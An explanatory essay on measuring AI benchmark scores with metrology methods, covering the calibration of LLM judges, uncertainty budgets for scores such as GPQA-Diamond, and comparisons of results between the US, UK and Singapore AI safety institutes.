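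With a judge like the one in the example, most of the saving comes from reuse. A laboratory that calibrates the judge once and uses it on twenty models needs 200 expert marks instead of 4,000. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on all twenty models.

### When the judge errs differently on another model

Suppose model A gets 75% of the questions right and model B gets 70%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both. It accepts 15% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, because B writes more persuasively. The raw scores are 71.3% for A and 72% for B. If the laboratory corrects both with the error rates found on A, it gets 75% for A and 76% for B, which still ranks the weaker model first. Grading more answers would make the laboratory more confident in this wrong ranking.

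The calibration answers are not commutable with B's. Lee and colleagues consider the assumption of equal errors realistic because the laboratory uses the same judge and prompt throughout, though they acknowledge that an answer's length or style could make the errors differ. Their Arena test didn't check this because they drew the calibration and test data from the same comparisons.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) did check it, by comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

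The correction made things worse because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, called Youden's $J$, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The correction formula divides by $J$, so it multiplies an error in the observed rate by about 1.3 when $J$ is 0.75, as in the chemistry example, and by about 11 when $J$ is 0.09.

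Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between models, which would have given a clear warning in biology. But in maths the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal. The study shows that a laboratory can't assume a calibration carries over to a new model, but not how often judges fail this badly, because it compares only one pair of models and results in its other subjects were mixed.

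A safer method, called PPI++, starts from expert marks on the tested model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\theta = \text{experts' rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, which leaves the experts' result almost unchanged. In the chemistry example, with 200 expert marks on a random sample and 1,000 further answers graded by the judge, the standard uncertainty would be about 2.2 points, lower than with either the experts alone or the corrected judge. But the experts have to mark a new sample for every model. In biology, even this method put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

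### Where the chain ends

All of these calculations treat the experts' marks as correct. If the chemists mislabelled 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, independently of the judge's own mistakes, the judge would seem to accept 86% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones. The laboratory would then correct an observed score of 75% to 83% instead of 80%. Nothing in the calibration data would reveal the problem, and the uncertainty formula doesn't include it.

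A laboratory that doubts its reference weight can send it to an institute with a better one. Chemists who disagree about a fact can look it up or do an experiment. If they disagree about whether an explanation is complete enough to count as right, they can ask another chemist, but that adds another opinion of the same kind. Lee and colleagues assume that experts don't disagree or that a protocol settles the matter. A protocol produces a single mark for each answer, but a different panel following the same protocol might give a different mark.

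Where experts systematically disagree, Lee and colleagues suggest defining the target by the distribution of human judgements. For example, the laboratory could measure the average share of chemistry lecturers who would accept an answer. An answer that seven out of ten would accept counts as 0.7, and disagreement becomes part of the measurand instead of an error. The laboratory can estimate this share by asking more lecturers, though somebody still has to decide whose opinion counts.

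### Does stopping at a convention count?

As with the International Unit, the stated reference need not be the SI. For Mohs hardness, the reference is a set of ten minerals from talc to diamond, and a geologist places a new mineral by testing which of them it scratches. According to Possolo and colleagues, some national standards consist only of an agreed method. In 2015, the committee that oversees BIPM decided that isotope ratios without a link to the SI should be traceable to recognised reference materials. An AI score can therefore be traceable to, for example, the marks a particular chemistry panel gives under a particular version of its protocol, as long as whoever claims traceability names that reference and the other links in the chain are sound.

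Possolo and colleagues describe the reference for labels as one that the relevant community recognises and accepts. A company's private answer key doesn't meet that description, so the company can't just name it as the reference.

A more serious difficulty is that a second panel may not give the same marks as the first, as the new ratings for WS353 showed, whereas topaz scratches quartz whoever does the test. Before other laboratories adopt a panel's marks as a convention, an independent panel should mark a sample of the same answers. If the two panels differ widely, the score is still traceable to the first panel, but few people elsewhere will have reason to care about it.

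### Energy and time

Some quantities in AI testing do trace to the SI. A laboratory can link the length of a test run to the definition of the second by checking its computer's clock against NIST's broadcast time signals and stating the uncertainty. It can trace electrical energy to the SI by combining calibrated measurements of voltage, current and time. Possolo and colleagues describe this approach for torque, which NIST doesn't calibrate directly but a laboratory can calculate from traceable measurements of force and length.

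Suppose a server draws an average of 6 kilowatts for 40 minutes while a model answers 500 questions. The server uses 4 kilowatt-hours, or 8 watt-hours per question, and a calibrated meter might measure this to within 1%. A buyer can use that figure to estimate electricity costs, and an engineer can use it to compare two versions of the software, but it does not measure whether the answers were right.

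Even these quantities need a full definition. The energy per question depends on whether the laboratory counts cooling and on how many requests the server handles at once. An evaluator who uses a model over the internet usually can't meter the provider's computers. The evaluator can time the replies accurately, but that time includes network delay and any wait in a queue, so it may depend more on the provider's traffic than on the model.

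Combining such a quantity with a score makes the result depend on the experts again. If 80% of the 500 answers are right, the model used 10 watt-hours per right answer. The standard uncertainty of that figure is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the score's own standard uncertainty of 3.8 percentage points. NIST's general rule is that a result is traceable only if every input that matters to it is traceable, so energy per right answer traces partly to the SI and partly to the panel of chemists.

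METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and it gives these estimates in minutes and hours, which are exact multiples of the second. A stopwatch can provide a traceable time for each person who does a task. But the estimate for a model also depends on which people METR timed, which tasks it chose and how it decided whether the model had succeeded, none of which can be calibrated with a clock.

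## Drawing up an uncertainty budget for an AI score

Every link in a calibration chain adds some uncertainty to a score, and so do the choice of questions, the prompt and the computers that run the model. An uncertainty budget lists these contributions and combines them into one figure. National laboratories used to do this in different ways. When BIPM surveyed them in the late 1970s, nearly all of the 21 that replied wanted a common method, but they didn't agree on what it should be. They eventually got one in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), now published by JCGM. The GUM requires a statement of uncertainty for physical measurements, because people can't compare results without one.

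### The GUM method

The laboratory first writes a measurement equation, $Y = f(X_1, \ldots, X_N)$, which gives the measurand $Y$ in terms of its inputs. For the cook, $Y$ was the scale's reading minus its error. The laboratory then assigns each input a best estimate and a standard uncertainty.

The GUM allows two ways of finding a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. The cook's four readings of 505, 506, 506 and 507 g have a standard deviation of 0.8 g, so their average has a standard uncertainty of 0.4 g. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. For example, the cook's display rounds to the nearest gram, so each reading could be off by up to half a gram. If every value within $\pm a$ is equally likely, the standard deviation is $a/\sqrt{3}$, which gives 0.3 g for the rounding.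 Once both figures are standard deviations, the GUM treats them alike.

The law of propagation of uncertainty combines the inputs:

$$u^2(y) = \sum_i c_i^2\,u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j\,r_{ij}\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)$$

Here $u(x_i)$ is the standard uncertainty of input $i$. The sensitivity coefficient $c_i$ is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. In the chemistry test, the correction for the judge's mistakes divided the observed score by 0.75, so the observed score had a coefficient of 1.33. The correlation $r_{ij}$ describes how closely the errors in two inputs move together. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero. The laboratory then multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty.

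This formula treats $f$ as a straight line near the best estimates, and the factor of 2 gives about 95% coverage only if the result has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A supplement to the GUM (JCGM, 2008) describes a simulation method for cases where either assumption fails. A computer draws a value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results can serve as the interval.

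Suppose a model gets 49 of 50 questions right. The usual formula gives 98% ± 4%, which includes impossible scores above 100%. A simulation that starts with every success rate equally plausible gives an interval from about 90% to 99.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula gives poor intervals on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, a better formula moves the interval by only about half a point.

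### A budget for a score of 77%

Suppose a model gets 77% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right in one run. The laboratory wants to know the model's success rate on graduate-level science questions of this kind, with any reasonable prompt and any reputable provider. Its measurement equation is

$$Y = s + \delta_{\text{prompt}} + \delta_{\text{provider}} + \delta_{\text{parsing}}$$

where $s$ is the raw score and each $\delta$ is a correction. The laboratory has no reason to think the score is too high or too low, so its best estimate of each correction is zero. Every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

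The first uncertainty follows from the score itself:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} = 3.0\ \text{points}$$

The other three figures are illustrative.

| Source | How the laboratory evaluates it | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Type A, from the formula above | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Prompt | Type A, from the spread of scores over several prompts | 1.7 | 2.9 |
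| Provider | Type B, from published comparisons that suggest a limit of 2.1 points either way | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Answer parsing | Type B, from a belief that the harness misreads at most 1 point's worth of answers either way | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Combined | Square root of the sum of squares | 3.7 | 13.7 |

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 77% ± 7.4 points. The questions account for about two thirds of the variance. Halving the parsing uncertainty would lower the expanded uncertainty only to 7.3 points, so a better parser is hardly worth the effort here.

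More questions would reduce the expanded uncertainty only up to a point. With 10,000 questions, the uncertainty in the first row would fall to 0.4 points, but the expanded uncertainty would still be 4.4 points. A laboratory that reported only the first row would then claim ± 0.8 points.

If the measurand is the score on exactly these 198 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. If the laboratory also averages enough runs to make run-to-run noise negligible, the first row drops out of the budget and the expanded uncertainty is 4.3. If the definition also names one prompt and one provider, those rows drop out too.

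The budget assumes that the four errors are independent, but some prompts might lead the model to write answers in a format that the harness misreads. If the prompt and parsing errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expanded uncertainty would rise from 7.4 to 7.7.

### Counting the same noise twice

Evaluators have had the basic formulas since at least 2024, when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out for language models. At the time, most question-and-answer tests had no error bars. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

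$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $x$ is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score on a single attempt at that question. The first part comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness in the answers.

The invented model from the section on measurands had an even chance of answering 44 of the 198 questions correctly. In a single run, the choice of questions contributes 2.5 points and the randomness in the model's answers 1.7, which combine to 3.0. So the 3.0 in the budget's first row already includes run-to-run noise. If a laboratory reran the test, saw the scores spread by 1.7 points and added a row for that spread, it would count the same noise twice and raise the expanded uncertainty from 7.4 to 8.1.

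The prompt row can contain the same mistake. If the laboratory tries ten prompts once each and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, part of that spread is run-to-run noise. Subtracting the run-to-run variance leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.4^2 - 1.7^2}$, or 1.7 points, for the prompts themselves.

Evaluators can also underestimate the noise in a score. The maths test MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. In one of Miller's analyses, treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the versions of each problem together raised it to 1.62.

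Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to reduce run-to-run noise. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) recommends this, along with a fixed random seed, because it usually reduces the number of runs needed. Miller advises against it unless zero is the temperature of interest. At zero, a model may always correctly answer a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and never one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. This removes the noise between runs but increases the differences between questions. It can also change the score. In Blackwell and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on 5,760 questions about compass directions rose from 55% to 59%. Miller's advice is better for anyone measuring a model as people normally use it, because lowering the temperature changes the measurand.

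### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A gets 152 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 142, a lead of 5.1 points. Their standard uncertainties are 3.0 and 3.2 points. If the laboratory combines these as if they were independent, the difference has a standard uncertainty of 4.4 points, and A's lead could easily be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and a hard set would have lowered both scores. Suppose both were right on 137 questions and both were wrong on 41, while only A was right on 15 and only B on 5. If each question scores +1 when only A was right, −1 when only B was, and 0 otherwise, the standard error of the average is 2.2 points instead of 4.4. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from about 0.6 to 9.5 points, so A is probably better.

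The propagation formula gives the same answer. A's score has a sensitivity coefficient of +1 and B's has −1, so the positive correlation between the scores, 0.74 here, reduces the uncertainty of their difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into a software package. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Noise from the prompt cancels out of a comparison between two models only if the prompt affects both equally. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small open models on 2,365 science questions, using four wordings and four orders of the answer options. Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B with no solved examples in the prompt, but 16.6 points above it with two. Averaging the two settings would have put Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hidden the reversal.

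Li and Ni treat a feature of the prompt as noise only if the reported result does not specify it and its versions are interchangeable. Wording and option order therefore count as noise, but the number of examples belongs in the definition of the measurand because people report "zero-shot" and "two-shot" accuracy separately. The reversal may not be typical. Li and Ni found 16 reversals in 270 comparisons, most of them involving the same Llama model, and that model's drop on the science questions disappeared when the examples came as earlier turns of a chat.

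### What repeated runs can buy

Running a test again reduces only the noise between runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps on code. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts, and an automatic judge checked each program. They calculate the largest factor by which unlimited runs could reduce a score's variance:

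$$1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

The median model had a factor of 1.34, so its interval could shrink by at most 14%. For the model with the noisiest answers, the limit was 23%. Repetition helped little because, on about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five. In a 2024 illustration, Miller assumed that difficulty was spread evenly, which gives a factor of 3.

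Some evaluators treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half the correct width for performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for performance on these 99. With proper intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard.

An evaluator should therefore usually spend money on more problems rather than more runs, unless a new problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts at an existing one. Two or three runs are still useful for estimating how much of the variance comes from differences between problems and how much from differences between runs. These figures come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would make repeated runs more valuable.

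*Watson & Holmes* (2026) found a similar balance on a reasoning test with 37 questions. The standard deviation between runs was 0.08, and including the choice of questions raised the standard uncertainty to 0.17. The test also ranks models against people, but the comparison sample had only five people. The best estimate for GPT-5 was the 98th percentile of human performance, and the lower end of the 95% interval was the 86th. Nearly all the uncertainty was below the estimate, which a single ± figure could not have shown.

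### Testing a judge model as an instrument

The standard way to check a gauge in a factory is a repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R, in which several operators measure the same parts several times. An engineer then works out how much of the spread comes from the gauge, the operators and real differences between the parts. If the parts differ by 0.01 mm and the gauge scatters by 0.05 mm, the gauge can't be used to sort them.

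Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, applied the same thinking to language models that judge other models' work. They had planned to study whether a judge could tell from a partial arithmetic solution if the final answer would be right. The judge first had to pass stability tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, but it failed them.

In the first test, a judge twice estimated the chance that each of four solutions was correct. The typical estimate changed by less than 0.01, but the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90. In most cases there was almost nothing to rank, since all four solutions were right or all four were wrong in 84% of the tasks. The smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth.

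In the second test, a judge ranked ten solutions, and Zhu and Zhang resent 100 identical requests a day later. The judge returned exactly the same ranking 78 times, short of the required 99. Follow-up tests found the same level of disagreement within a single day, so the overnight delay wasn't the cause. Four providers had median agreement rates of 74% to 88%. On the team's own server, agreement was about 99% when it was quiet and 89% when it was also handling other requests.

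These results would look better for many uses, because an exact match of ten positions is a strict requirement. In the same 100 replays, the best solution matched 95 times and the order within pairs matched 98.6% of the time. Zhu and Zhang also blame their pass marks, which they had set without a pilot study. A pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the judges could not reach those marks. A laboratory drawing up a budget should therefore measure a judge's noise on the kind of answers the judge will grade before deciding what differences it can report.

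Judges are also inconsistent on simpler verdicts. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) tested the conversion of database code from one system to another. Even at temperature zero, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. If two gradings of 198 answers disagreed that often, and the changes were independent, this noise alone would give a single grading a standard uncertainty of about 2 points. The first row of the budget above would already include this noise, because that row covers all noise that varies from answer to answer.

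### Prompts, judges and providers together

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) comes closest to a full uncertainty budget for AI scores. In one experiment, three judge models graded 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety test. Each judge graded each response eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

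The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. The judges mostly agreed on how many responses were safe, but not on which ones. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. The full design would reduce it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

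The percentages would be different on another test. The judges rated 94% of the responses safe, so a few borderline cases produced most of the disagreement. A different statistical model of the same data raised the judges' share from 44% to 87%, though the ranking of the sources stayed the same.

Messing found that the usual standard error on MMLU was 57% too small. The larger standard error used for this comparison also includes uncertainty from the choice of model. Including it makes sense for a claim about language models in general, but a buyer who wants to know about one particular model should leave it out.

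The provider term can be small. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through each of two providers, and it averaged 83.3% through Microsoft and 84.0% through OpenAI. The 0.7-point difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI found in its provider tests that cut-off answers and failed requests can cause larger gaps, so a laboratory can't copy the provider term from someone else's budget.

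### Hierarchical models

Test results often come in layers, with several attempts at each question, several questions in each topic and several topics in each test. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software that estimates the variation at all the layers together.

A hierarchical model helps most when data are scarce, as in agent tests where one task may cost hundreds of dollars. Suppose an agent solves three of four cryptography tasks, or 75%, but about half the tasks in other topics. The hierarchical model moves the cryptography score towards the others, by an amount that depends on how much topics usually differ. If the other results count for as much as six extra cryptography tasks with three successes, the estimate is six out of ten, or 60%. Luettgau and colleagues say that their method gives stable estimates even with fewer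 than 20 results.

This method requires more assumptions. An evaluator has to choose a prior, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and the choice can matter a lot when there are few results. Luettgau and colleagues see an advantage in the prior at least being written down. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that the method's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling groups of results.

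Similar questions can also form groups that nobody has labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use a language model's numerical representations of the questions to find such groups. On tests of resistance to attack, this reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%.

NIST recommends a related approach in AI 800-3, a statistical report from February 2026. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of it, evaluators should say whether they are estimating "benchmark accuracy", on exactly the questions in the test, or "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. The worked budget gave 4.3 points for the first measurand and 7.4 for the second. NIST analysed 22 models on three tests, including GPQA-Diamond, and found that the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.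 Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST's statistical models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy and separated variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, they tended to get the same questions right or wrong every time. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions differed less in difficulty. More runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the fallacies, while more questions would reduce it more for the table problems.

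Generalized accuracy is defined over a population of questions, but AI evaluators almost never draw their questions at random from one. Zhou and colleagues admit that their test was the 100 newest problems available. The 3.0-point figure in the worked budget therefore depends on the assumption that the 198 questions resemble a random sample, which no calculation on those questions can check.

### What the budget can't hold

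A budget can include a bias if the laboratory can estimate it. Suppose there is good evidence that the model saw between 0% and 10% of the questions in training, with every value equally likely. The earlier formula for leaked questions then puts the score without leakage between 74.4% and 77%, so the laboratory would subtract 1.3 points and add a row of about 0.7 points. Without such evidence, the share could be 30% and the corrected score 67%, which is outside the interval of 77% ± 7.4. A row wide enough to cover every possible leak would make the result useless, so the laboratory should instead state that the budget assumes no leakage.

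Choosing the wrong measurand is worse, because no row in the budget can correct for it. If a hospital wants to know how often a model gives safe advice to patients, a score on multiple-choice medical questions measures something else, even if its uncertainty budget is perfect.

Selective reporting also invalidates an uncertainty budget. Suppose a developer tries ten combinations of prompt and provider and publishes only the best score. With the uncertainties in the table, that score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, even if the developer conducted every run honestly. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many attempts the developer made.

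Even good laboratories miss errors, as BIPM did with its working standards for the kilogram. JCGM's supplement quotes the GUM's warning that evaluating uncertainty is "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one".

### Does expert judgement belong in a budget?

The provider and parsing rows of the worked budget depend partly on somebody's opinion. JCGM's supplement allows this. It defines a probability distribution as a description of what people know about a quantity, and lists professional judgement among the kinds of information that can be used to construct one.

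Statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency object to combining an engineer's belief about the limits of a provider's effect with measured spreads. A laboratory that repeats a test many times can check whether 95% of its intervals contain the right value. It can't check the engineer's belief in the same way, so the combined figure looks more objective than it is. A company testing its own product would also have a reason to choose narrow limits.

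However, leaving out the provider row amounts to entering zero, which is also a judgement and usually a worse one. The practical answer is to include such rows, say who estimated them and why, and show how the result would change if the estimate were wrong. If the provider uncertainty were 2.4 points instead of 1.2, the expanded uncertainty would rise from 7.4 to 8.5 for science questions in general, and from 4.3 to 6.0 for exactly these 198 questions. A laboratory making the narrower claim therefore has more reason to replace the judgement with a measurement.

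## Comparing results between evaluators

A laboratory can prepare a careful uncertainty budget and still miss its largest error. One of the best ways to find such an error is to have another laboratory measure the same thing. Chemists, hospitals and calibration laboratories do this routinely, under rules that make it hard to adjust a result after seeing the others. Government AI institutes have compared results a few times since November 2024, under looser rules. Their first comparison exposed a fault that had changed one institute's score on a school maths test by six points.

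### How an interlaboratory comparison works

*Interlaboratory comparison*, the definition of the term by the international chemistry union IUPAC, lists steps that all such comparisons share. A coordinator plans the comparison, obtains one or more items, checks them and sends them to laboratories with instructions. The laboratories measure the items and report their results. The coordinator evaluates these and gives feedback, and then somebody acts on it, for example by repairing an instrument.

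To compare results, laboratories have to measure the same thing. *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World*, from the Dutch metrology institute VSL, describes two ways to arrange this. Each laboratory can get its own sample, such as a cylinder of a gas mixture, or a single item, such as a resistor or a flow meter, can travel from one laboratory to the next. Separate samples might differ, so coordinators test a batch for homogeneity before sending it out. The *Statistical Manual* (2019) from Chemical Proficiency Testing, an Australian government scheme, sets out a procedure for this test.

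The laboratories don't know the right answer or one another's results. They use their normal procedures, because the aim is to test their everyday work, not what they can achieve with special care. The coordinator then publishes the results under code numbers, so each laboratory can find its own result but can't identify the others.

To judge the results, the coordinator needs an assigned value for the item, which can come from how the item was made, from a reference laboratory or from the participants' own results. IUPAC warns that a value from one participating laboratory lets people compare the results but does not by itself make them traceable.

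### Two ways to score a result

The z-score compares a laboratory's error with the spread that the coordinator is willing to accept:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{assigned}}}{\sigma_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result and $\sigma_{\text{target}}$ is a target standard deviation. ISO (2022) gives several ways to set this target, including expert opinion, experience from earlier rounds and the data from the current round. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, according to Eurachem's leaflet on proficiency testing. A score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action.

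The other common score, $E_n$, compares the difference between two results with their expanded uncertainties $U_1$ and $U_2$:

$$E_n = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}}$$

A value above 1 or below −1 suggests that the results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can easily explain. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, notes that calibration laboratories often use this score.

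Suppose a coordinator prepares water with 50 micrograms of lead per litre, with an expanded uncertainty of 1, and sets a target standard deviation of 2.5. One laboratory reports 56 ± 8, which gives a z-score of 2.4 but an $E_n$ of only 0.7. Another reports 53 ± 1, which gives a z-score of 1.2 and an $E_n$ of 2.1. The first result is too rough for the coordinator's purpose, although its stated uncertainty is large enough to cover the error. The second laboratory has understated its uncertainty, but its result is close enough to be useful.

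### Proficiency tests and key comparisons

A comparison meant to judge the laboratories is called a proficiency test. The organisers follow ISO/IEC 17043, which sets requirements for competence, impartiality and confidentiality. Accredited laboratories are expected to take part where a suitable test exists. A bad result can have consequences outside the laboratory. For example, IUPAC cites a law that requires the organiser to tell a regulator when a laboratory fails to detect an infectious disease.

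National metrology institutes use key comparisons, like those for the kilogram, to show that their measurement standards are equivalent. No higher laboratory can supply the right answer, so the reference value normally comes from the comparison. These comparisons usually take several years. In CCM's *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022), one institute finds a suitable object, circulates it, processes the data and writes a report, which the participants and several committees review. According to BIPM, regional comparisons then link more institutes to the reference value without changing it. If a committee decides that a reference value is inappropriate, BIPM's rules let it report how closely each pair of institutes agrees.

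Another type is the pilot comparison. *Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting Key, Supplementary and Pilot Comparisons* (2017), from BIPM's committee for electricity (CCEM), describes it as a preparatory exercise for new subjects or measurands. The AI institutes' exercises are closest to this type, so it would be unfair to judge them as failed proficiency tests.

### Three institutes test Llama

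In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the results. One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the US got 96.4% and Singapore got 89.9%.

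The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their harnesses extracted final answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The US and UK published their scores as 96.4 ± 0.5 and 94.8 ± 0.6. These figures look like standard errors, because the usual formula gives 0.5 and 0.6 points for scores at these levels on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. Doubling them gives the expanded uncertainties, so

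$$E_n = \frac{96.4 - 94.8}{\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.2^2}} \approx 1.0$$

which is right at the limit. Singapore gave no uncertainty, but the same formula supplies one for the table below.

| Test | Results compared | Difference (points) | $E_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | US and Singapore's first result | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | US and Singapore's corrected result | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | UK and Singapore's corrected result | 1.4 | 0.9 |
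| GSM8K | US and UK | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | US and UK | 9.4 | 9.4 |

These values of $E_n$ are too low. The formula assumes independent errors, but the institutes all used the same questions.

Comparing the runs question by question, as one would for two models, corrects this. The 1.6-point gap between the US and UK runs corresponds to 21 questions. Suppose the model got 29 questions right only in the US run and 8 right only in the UK run. The difference then has a standard error of 0.46 points instead of 0.78, and $E_n$ rises to about 1.7. If these invented counts are close to the real ones, the US and UK harnesses differed in some way that was missed in debugging.

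SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Singapore scored 77.5, the UK 73.3 ± 0.4 and the US 82.7 ± 0.3. The institutes had chosen different prompts on purpose. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples, and the US asked the model to reason first and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions. The US and UK were therefore measuring different things, so the $E_n$ of 9.4 between them, which would be alarming in a calibration laboratory, doesn't mean that either was wrong.

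### What joint debugging cost

In a proficiency test, Singapore's result would have stayed at 89.9%. The institutes would have looked for the fault after the coordinator scored everyone, and another round with a different model would have shown whether the repair worked. In the pilot, the technical teams met every week and compared results as they went. That was a good way to find bugs, but it means the agreement between 96.2% and 96.4% is not independent evidence that the two institutes' harnesses are sound.

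People also look hardest for bugs when results disagree. If the same parsing fault had lowered all three scores by six points, the institutes would have agreed from the start and had little reason to read the transcripts.

As a partial remedy, the institutes suggested registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results. Registration would have revealed the differences in prompts on SQuAD2.0 before anyone ran the model. It might not have revealed the parsing fault, because a description of the method would probably omit a fault the programmers hadn't noticed.

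### Ten languages, but mostly one laboratory

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 work in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and copyright (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran all the tests. Only Japan and Australia repeated any of them independently, in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing set-ups. The institutes were therefore mainly dividing the work, by grading answers in the languages they knew.

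Human graders and the judge model disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Human grades were a shaky reference too. Telugu and Farsi each had a single annotator, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues recommend more cross-checking and blind testing of the annotators.

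Some prompts also had different right answers in different countries. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Cantonese speakers in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A definition of this measurand therefore has to name a jurisdiction.

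### Agents and broken test environments

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. One part, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each language. This time, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the annotators.

The judges disagreed with the human annotators more often than in the previous exercise. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one judge disagreed on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. The languages, models and tasks also differed between the exercises, so these figures can't show exactly how much harder agents are to grade.

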